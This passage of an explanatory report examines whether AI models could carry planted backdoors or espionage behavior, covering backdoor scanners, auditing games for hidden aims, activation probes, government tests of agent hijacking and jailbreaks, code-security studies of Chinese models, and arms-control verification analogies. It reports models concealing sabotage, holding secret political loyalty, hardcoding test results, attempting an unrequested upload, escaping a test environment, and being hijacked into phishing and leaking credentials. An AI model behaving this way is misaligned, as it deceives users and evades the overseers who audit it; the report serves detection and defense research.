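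1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It collects the fragments that recur most often in this text.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions. A fragment looks suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the answer becomes unusually predictable, and if the answer differs a lot from the usual one.
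4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on other prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior drastically.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the models it missed, the real trigger was never on the shortlist. Two earlier detection methods did worse on these models than their own developers had reported, which is a reason to treat any new method's first results with caution.

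The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But with so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent, by the same reasoning as before. Even a low rate would matter to someone scanning a public library of models. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 1 percent of the clean ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every nine backdoors it found.

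The largest model in the test had 14 billion weights, and GLM-5 has about 53 times as many. All the backdoors also came from a short round of extra training, so the results may not apply to behavior a provider planted from the start. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it as one of several defenses.

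A biased summary for the Danish ministry would be especially hard to detect, because it would differ from brief to brief and the trigger could be a brief's subject. A newer method might give the auditor a clue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for the sleeper agent with the deployment tag. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw them would know which subject to investigate.

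An auditor may even be able to find part of a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports a statistic, calculated from the weights alone, that ranks one of the trigger's own tokens above every other token in the vocabulary. But when Khilar played an attacker who knew how the method worked, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. A foreign intelligence service would read the same papers as the auditor, so a result against a backdoor whose designer wasn't expecting the test probably overstates how well the test would work against such a service.

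### Searching for a hidden aim

A planted behavior doesn't need a trigger phrase. For example, a model might favor one country's interests whenever a conversation offers an opportunity, and do so in a different way each time. To test whether such an aim can be uncovered, researchers plant one in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it.

In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams worked out that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. In another game that year, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and querying the models was not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions both results and points out that such games are hard to repeat because a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

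AI auditors don't have this problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post, describes one that could chat with the model, analyze data and examine the model's internals. It solved Anthropic's game in 13 percent of attempts. When it failed, it was often because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

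Auditors do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. But a hostile provider would presumably train its model to conceal the sabotage, which the researchers hadn't done.

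Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test using models that do conceal their behavior. They trained each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. Varying the training methods produced 56 models. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

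| Tools the auditor had | Runs that found the behavior |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the target write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the beginning of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
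| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The results varied widely with how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs. On the hardest, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real planted behavior would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that all 56 models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behavior developed more gradually, because a short round of extra training tends to leave recognizable traces.

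The auditor sometimes failed because it misread evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this, but the auditor took it for flattery. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A scan of its internals pointed to programming tests, but the auditor asked only general questions about code. The auditor also followed false leads because the honesty adjustment made models admit to faults they didn't have.

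Even the better figures are too favorable because the auditor had ten guesses. A successful run could contain one right answer and nine wrong ones, and the auditor had to name a hidden behavior every time. A ministry deciding whether to reject a model needs to know how often the auditor would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, which this score doesn't measure. The ministry also won't have known answers to check the guesses against when it tests DeepSeek or Kimi.

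Another experiment came closer to what governments fear. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The model encouraged users with certain extreme views to act on them in ways that would help the politician. It did this in about 70 percent of suitable conversations and almost never did it for a different politician. Otherwise, it behaved like a normal assistant.

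Auditors who could only exchange text with the models tried five techniques, including direct questions. They found nothing when they knew that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew which views would bring it out. Thirty failed attempts alone would be consistent with a detection rate of up to about 10 percent, but in both cases every technique failed on every model. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17 percent of attempts.

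Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, which couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from clean ones. Even when given the name and the views, it produced many false positives. The smallest loyal model showed the behavior in 40 percent of audits, but the clean model of the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent, so an auditor relying on that test would have flagged the wrong model.

This matters a good deal for intelligence work, because a government that suspects a foreign model can at least guess whose interests it might serve. It makes sense, for example, to test a Chinese model on Taiwan or an American one on Greenland. But a provider could also make its model favor a company or official that no auditor would think to test for.

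### Does access to the weights help?

Many experts recommend giving auditors the weights, and Microsoft's scanner can't work without them. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that read or adjusted the model's internals helped only in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, but lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. The best tools all used prompts, but they needed unusual control over the text going into the model, which a hosted service may not allow. Having the weights can therefore help even an auditor who uses only prompts.

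Inspecting a model's internals detects planted behavior very well in some controlled experiments. In a follow-up to the sleeper agent study, researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the classifier compares a prompt that sets off the backdoor with one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly more than 99 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build the classifier.

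A classifier of this kind detects a backdoor as it activates. It is more useful as an alarm in a running system than as a test beforehand, because an auditor who can't find the trigger won't activate the backdoor. It also works only if the trigger leaves the expected trace. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which a Latin phrase makes English text continue in French. Simple classifiers checking for French still identified the text as English through most of the later stages of the model's calculation, so a defense that searched for French there would have missed the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same family of models with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features people can often interpret, because these tools may detect triggers that ordinary classifiers miss.

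The internal features that represent a planted aim can stand out clearly. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to pursue odd aims, such as promoting an invented dessert, and then compared their internal features with those of a reference group of models. The feature that represented the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. However, the researchers used conversations in which the model was already pushing its aim, and an auditor who had such conversations could probably find the aim by reading them.

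Finding planted behavior depends heavily on what the auditor already knows. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Another approach uses a second model, called an activation oracle, to describe the audited model's activations in words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the case where the auditor has no candidates for the hidden objective as both the hardest and the most important. There, ranking the oracle's answers by confidence scored above 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This would help an auditor decide what to check first, but it's far from good enough to clear a model.

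Training data may reveal more than weights. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the data behind their loyal models and rate how worrying each conversation was. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, although more of the conversations it flagged were harmless at that level. But random samples of a full training set would nearly always miss a few hundred bad documents. A provider that had planted something could also leave the incriminating documents out of what it gave the auditor, unless a proof of training tied the data to the finished model.

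### Can a user remove a backdoor without finding it?

If detection is unreliable, a user might prefer to treat every model as if it had a backdoor and try to remove it with further training. TikTok's American venture promised to retrain its algorithm, and Airbnb already customizes the Qwen models it runs. But the sleeper agents are good evidence that ordinary retraining can leave a planted behavior in place. The new examples don't include the trigger, so they do little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

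More specialized retraining has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that trains the model to behave well even while its activations are disturbed. This method removed backdoors more effectively from the tested models, without anyone knowing the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a suspect model to describe its own trigger, which the user could then block or train away. Neither method can show that no backdoor remains, because the user would have to test the retrained model for the same unknown behavior. The retrained model would also need a new audit.

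Retraining also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can rebuild any neural network, at roughly the same size, so that the standard method of further training doesn't change it. A customer would probably notice, because the model would never learn anything new, but the result means that retraining offers no general guarantee against planted behavior.

Filtering the prompts takes less work. A filter can block a trigger that somebody has already found, but not one that thousands of different prompts satisfy. Adding small random changes to every input may disrupt a trigger that depends on exact details. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this works only if the user knows roughly how large a change the attacker needs to make, and an attacker who knows about the defense can plan around it. Rewording the ministry's briefs might remove a secret string of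 characters, but it wouldn't remove a trigger based on their subject, Greenland.

For some tasks, users can provably remove planted behavior without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is an untrusted program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To find 700 + 250, the user picks a random number, say 113, and has the program compute 700 + 113 and 250 − 113. It returns 813 and 137, which the user then has it add to get 950.

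The program never receives the original question, so an error planted for that question has no effect. Each of the three steps has a 15 percent chance of hitting some other error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong answer quickly becomes tiny.

This method needs only query access, so it would work even on a hosted model. But the task must let the user break a question into random pieces and combine the answers. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as short decision trees. Scoring loan applications might qualify, but nobody knows how to split a confidential brief into random pieces and combine the answers into a summary.

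Users can also check a model's output without first determining whether the model has a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, an automated checker, to count flaws in code their models wrote, and a bank could run a similar check on everything its coding model writes. The check would catch some planted flaws as well as accidental ones, but not a flaw designed to escape it. The ministry has no such checker for its summaries. It could compare them with summaries of the same briefs by a model from an unrelated provider, but an official would still have to read the most important briefs in the original.

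## What have tests of Chinese models actually found?

Unlike researchers who sabotage a model themselves, outside testers of a released Chinese model don't know whether there is anything to find. As of early December 2026, no public test has shown that a developer planted an espionage backdoor in a released model. Testers have found weak defenses, political censorship, code that seems to be less secure when written for some customers, and one attempt to upload a file to Beijing. A developer could have caused any of these on purpose, but they could also be accidental results of censorship training or poor engineering.

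### Hijacking and jailbreaks

The best-known tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. NIST reported that agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents running leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Another test covered jailbreaks, or ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American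 models.

Neither result is evidence that a developer planted the weakness. Chinese intelligence could exploit an agent that follows instructions in any email, but so could a criminal or the CIA, and a developer that wanted secret access would have little reason to create a weakness anyone could use. Jailbreaks have even less to do with espionage, because the attacker is usually the model's own user.

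Poor engineering is the most likely explanation for DeepSeek's weak defenses, and a later test of another Chinese model supports it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available attacks could hijack the model. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. So a model trained under Chinese law doesn't have to have weak defenses. But Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a different company from DeepSeek, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek has fixed its own models.

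CAISI's test setup may have widened the gap. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it ran the Chinese weights on its own servers but reached the closed American models through online services with the companies' filters switched on. It warned that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. The DeepSeek tests also used locally run weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This setup is the right test for someone planning to self-host but a less fair comparison of the companies' products.

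DeepSeek's own service did little to protect a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from attacks. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that three kinds of attack through the service succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject tested.

### Censorship that depends on the language

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Poor engineering doesn't explain this well. The censorship is probably deliberate, but it isn't planted behavior, because Chinese rules openly require it.

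How often a model repeats the party's talking points depends heavily on the language of the question. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in four languages. On average, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic.

This pattern suggests that the censorship is meant for readers in China, or that the model absorbed official positions from Chinese text. If Moonshot had wanted to influence foreigners, it would probably have slanted the model's English answers more. The result also shows that an audit in one language can miss bias in another. A ministry that tests a model only in English might think it nearly free of party influence, then use it to summarize Chinese documents and get much more slanted summaries.

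### What the 2026 assessments covered

CAISI published three more assessments of Chinese models between May and July 2026. They were mostly about how capable the models are.

| Model | Published | What the testers measured | Bearing on espionage or planting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, party narratives | Indirect: hijacking exposes users' data to any attacker |
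| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, censorship in four languages | Indirect: shows political slant, but not hidden conduct |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards against misuse | Indirect: hijacking again |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, and willingness to help with them | None |

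In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

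These figures help governments estimate what an attacker could do with Kimi K3. They don't show whether the model would work against a company that used it for legitimate work, for example by leaving a legal risk out of a summary. A model could do that even if it scored zero on every hacking test.

Kimi K3 also broke out of a British government testing environment, according to an American security firm cited in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Such escapes are alarming, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models.

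### Does DeepSeek write worse code for Tibetans?

The American security company CrowdStrike looked for something closer to a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention a subject that Beijing considers sensitive. The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography.
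2. They added details about the customer that had nothing to do with the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions, including one with no added details.
3. They sent each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers from each model they tested. They ran DeepSeek's raw weights, so filters in its app couldn't affect the result.
4. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. When a person scored 85 of the answers, the model's judgments of which code was vulnerable were 91 percent accurate.

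CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt made no political reference. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent contained severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent.

The Tibet figure is fairly weak evidence by itself. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 answers. If the 19 percent baseline also came from 250 answers, it represents about 48, and chance alone would produce about two increases this large among 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet, and those three subjects would be unlikely to stand out together by chance.

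DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then gave a stock refusal. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", which is misleading because the model refused openly and nobody had disabled it remotely.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad, unintended effects. Training that favors the party's positions may have taught the model to associate "Uyghurs" with something bad, so it behaves badly in general when the word appears. CrowdStrike stressed that it didn't have enough information to be sure.

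The model's mistakes support this explanation. In one example involving a Tibetan financial institution, the code wasn't valid and would have failed as soon as anyone ran it. In another, the model built a website for Uyghurs and left the administrator's page open to everyone. A competent saboteur would want working code with a flaw that was hard to notice. But Tibetan and Uyghur groups are plausible targets for Chinese intelligence, so the choice of victims doesn't rule out deliberate sabotage.

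### A similar result for Qwen

The closest thing to a replication tested another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reported that the model was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable app for an American defense contractor than for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, also found that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read other users' secrets. Asking for secure code didn't solve the problem.

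The 19 percent is a relative figure. 三村 (2026) reports in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* that attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for the American contractor and 59 percent of those for the Chinese one. Most of the apps were hackable for both contractors, and a bank that worried only about the political gap would overlook that larger danger.

American models also often write insecure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 200 tasks designed to invite a particular security flaw. The models solved 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw. Poor engineering can easily explain why so much of Qwen's code is insecure, but not why the rate depends on who the customer is.

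Hirundo then altered Qwen3-Coder to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original. The experiment is the best evidence so far that a political gap in code security can be a side effect of censorship training. It isn't conclusive, because the alteration might also have removed a planted rule that depended on the model's political associations.

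Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so it benefits when customers worry. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a review by the anoni.net community, found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team as of November 1.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 Cohere, the Canadian provider, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the attempt.

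This looks more like espionage than anything CAISI or CrowdStrike found, but deliberate collection seems unlikely. The string contained nothing valuable, Cohere saw such behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a normal rule when Cohere reran the prompt.

The security company Check Point then replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times and let the model fill in the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). A spy would normally want the data to arrive at an address he controls. But every replay began after the model had started the command, so the experiment couldn't show why the model tried to upload anything or how often it would.

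The behavior could be an innocent result of training. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks in thousands of simulated computer environments. If Alibaba's simulators regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned the habit there, according to *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026). This would be poor engineering rather than planting or censorship. Alibaba could help settle the matter by showing outsiders the simulators.

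Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behavior was deliberate. It sells its own models to governments, so it stands to gain from distrust of free Chinese ones, as Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) points out. But Cohere released its raw records and a script for repeating the test. One person who was skeptical at first studied them and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

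A company running the model can stop the upload by blocking unapproved connections, without first knowing whether the behavior was deliberately planted or unintended.

### What evidence would show intent?

The three explanations predict different results, so researchers could do more to separate them.

| What to examine | Deliberate planting | Side effect of censorship training | Poor engineering |
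| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code for different customers | Worse for intelligence targets | Worse for anyone the party disapproves of | About equally bad for everyone |
| The flaws themselves | Subtle flaws that an attacker could find and use again | Mixed flaws, including code that doesn't run | Mixed flaws, including code that doesn't run |
| Versions from before and after censorship training | Gap could appear at any stage | Gap appears or grows with that training | No consistent political gap |
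| Training records | Examples that pair a trigger with harmful conduct | Political examples, but none teaching sabotage | Careless data or badly designed simulators |

The comparison in the last row could provide the strongest evidence, but only the developer has the full records. The other comparisons can mislead if the developer expects them. Crypto AG's designers tried to make deliberate weaknesses look like honest mistakes, and an AI developer could do the same by hiding a few deliberate flaws among many careless ones.

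One of the customers named in CrowdStrike's test, an organization "run by the Islamic State", offers a useful comparison. If models from every country wrote worse code for it, it would be more plausible that models do this for disapproved groups in general. CrowdStrike's published account gives no rate for that customer.

For now, poor engineering best explains the hijacking and jailbreak results, and probably the Qwen upload. If the differences in code security hold up in independent tests, the best explanation for them is a side effect of political training. Deliberate planting could also explain the results of both code studies, but neither found the kind of precise, reusable flaw that would make it the best explanation.

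Officials may know more than the public does. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Their November 2026 report has a classified annex, and outsiders can't weigh any evidence it contains. The warning about ordinary evaluations applies equally to American models.

### Who is doing the testing?

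CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which banned Kaspersky and restricted Huawei's supply of chips. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

But its results haven't always suited that message. In May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that Kimi K2 showed little censorship in English and that GLM-5.2 was resistant to hijacking. These findings make it less likely that CAISI simply writes what its political superiors want. The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because a test that counts only Chinese Communist Party narratives can't show whether an American model repeats the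 US government's.

Other groups have confirmed parts of CAISI's work. FAR.AI also found weak safeguards in a later DeepSeek model, and Britain's institute took part in the Kimi K3 tests. Britain is an American ally, so its participation would reassure a Danish official more than a Chinese one. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and run similar tests, but they can't repeat CAISI's hijacking tests exactly because CAISI keeps that benchmark private, which also stops developers from training their models to pass it.

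Evaluators have run some of the same tests on American models. CAISI used a public framework from ETH Zurich to try to hijack agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CrowdStrike gave its coding prompts to models from two Western companies. But CrowdStrike chose most of its political triggers because they might be sensitive in Beijing. A fair test of American models would use subjects that are sensitive in Washington, or compare the code a model writes for an American contractor with the code it writes for a European competitor.

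There is some evidence of political slant in American models too. Bot Mutiny also reported that in forced choices about the midterm elections, Grok, from Elon Musk's company, picked the Republican 92 percent of the time, and an OpenAI model picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how ChatGPT behaves. A Chinese model's political slant doesn't prove that its developer works for an intelligence service, just as few people would take these figures as proof that either American company does.

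## Can states that distrust each other verify AI claims as they verify arms agreements?

Chinese and American officials have little reason to accept each other's verdicts on AI models. The United States and Russia also distrusted each other over nuclear weapons, yet they agreed to inspections. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. In almost a year, the Americans carried out 16 and the Russians 17, according to remarks quoted in *Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015). The treaty also gave each side data on how many warheads the other's missiles carried.

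Arms control didn't require the two governments to like each other, which is why many people who want agreements on AI take it as their model. The closest parallel to verifying AI claims is checking an object whose owner can't let inspectors look inside, a problem that arms inspectors haven't fully solved.

### A warhead in a sealed container

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads. The host country brings out a closed container and says it holds a warhead. The inspectors need to verify this, because the host could hand over a fake and keep the real one. But they can't open the container, because the design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

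A radiation detector could help, since plutonium gives off gamma rays that reveal its composition. The host may consider the exact composition secret too. The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the detector's reading, compares it with an agreed standard, and shows the inspectors only "pass" or "fail". An inspection would then go roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a property that a genuine warhead must have, and on how to measure it.
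2. Both sides examine the detector and the barrier.
3. The host brings the container, the detector takes its reading, and the barrier shows the result.
4. The inspectors seal the container and keep track of it until the host dismantles the warhead, so that nobody can swap the contents.

The second step is the hardest because each side will suspect an instrument that the other supplied. The host worries that the instrument secretly records the reading, while the inspectors worry that it shows "pass" regardless of what is in the container.

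Random selection reduces this problem. For example, the host could build ten identical instruments and let the inspectors choose one to use and four to take home and dismantle. If the host had rigged two of them, there would be about an 11 percent chance that the inspectors used a rigged one and dismantled only sound ones. Rigging more or fewer would lower that chance. The method assumes that the inspectors would recognize a rigged instrument when they dismantled it. They also can't take home the one they used, because it might still contain the secret reading.

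Another approach avoids recording the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed that the host preload a set of detectors with the negative of a real warhead's image. A genuine warhead would fill in exactly what was missing and produce a blank picture, while a fake would leave a visible mark. The inspectors would choose at random which detectors to use on which object, so the host couldn't pair a fake with a negative made to match it. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes how a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked through the idea. The method still requires at least one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine.

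### What Britain and Norway found

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began working on these problems together in 2007. Their scientists designed an information barrier jointly, using ordinary commercial electronics. It passes a sample only if

*amount of plutonium-239 ÷ amount of plutonium-240 > agreed threshold*

Plutonium made for weapons typically has a high ratio. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the team tested the device in 2012 on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. The team then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples.

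In the laboratory, the device could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. The two governments still called it a research tool and said that several problems would make it difficult to use in the field. A pass also doesn't prove that a container holds a warhead, because a host could put weapons-grade plutonium in it without one.

The team wrote the device's software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to check. Ada needs a compiler, while assembly code is much closer to what the machine runs and so leaves less room for the kind of compiler trouble that Huawei's inspectors had.

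People caused as much difficulty as electronics. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors practiced a first visit to a British site, whose hosts had been told to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything. The hosts withheld the building plans and described the building's purpose so vaguely that the inspectors misunderstood it. The inspectors couldn't identify possible routes for smuggling material out. They also couldn't judge whether their seals would work, because the hosts wouldn't discuss how the container was made. They left without a suitable inspection plan.

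Britain and the United States ran a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011, with Britain playing the host, a country dismantling a warhead, and the United States playing the monitors. The two teams negotiated the equipment and procedures together, according to *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that they still quarreled over who should check the equipment. The hosts wanted an equal part in the checks because a botched one could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The monitors found this controlling, and when they refused, the hosts began to doubt their sincerity.

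These were close allies taking part in an exercise, so rivals should expect worse. A larger group of countries, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, was more hopeful after its own exercise. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that monitored dismantlement should be possible, although tough challenges remained.

The most useful idea from the British and Norwegian work is its distinction between trust and confidence. The two governments point out that states may be highly confident they would notice cheating even if they trust each other very little, and may have no means of noticing it even if they trust each other a great deal. A verification system has to produce confidence whatever the level of trust. The governments also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake growing trust in them for confidence in the process.

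### Would the same conditions hold for a company selling a model?

Inspections between states are useful under conditions that a customer of a foreign AI provider often can't reproduce.

Inspectors need a narrow claim to check, such as how many warheads a missile carries or whether a plutonium sample is above a threshold. The claim that a machine has loaded particular weights is just as narrow, and attestation or a cryptographic proof can test it. It is much broader to claim that a model contains no planted behavior, and nobody has defined a measurement or a threshold for that, so an information barrier would have nothing to compare.

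Access also has to be reciprocal, or the inspecting side needs some other leverage. If the Americans had obstructed Russian inspectors, the Russians could have obstructed American ones. The Danish ministry has no model that an American or Chinese provider wants to inspect. It can only threaten to take its business elsewhere, which may not worry a large company much. The United States and China are better placed to trade access, because each has models that the other would like to examine.

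The injured side must have time to respond to a violation. A country that secretly breaks a limit on missiles usually has to build many before they change the military balance, and inspectors may find them first. But a provider that hosts its own model can change it between questions, and a ministry can't take back a confidential brief once somebody has copied it. Self-hosting restores some of that time, because the user decides when to install a new version.

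Cheating must also have consequences. A state that catches the other side cheating can leave the treaty and start building again. A state also needs a rule for a partner that refuses inspection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. A customer can adopt the same rule and automate it, since the ministry's computer can withhold a brief whenever attestation fails.

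Punishing a planted behavior is harder. The customer would have to show that it was deliberate, and Britain couldn't settle that question about Huawei's flaws after years of inspection. The penalty, lost customers, may also fall on the provider rather than on the intelligence service that ordered it to cheat.

### What the AI proposals would verify

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed for a hypothetical case in which the United States and China agree to limit something dangerous, such as training very large models, and each wants proof that the other is keeping to the limit. They are not designed to protect a customer.

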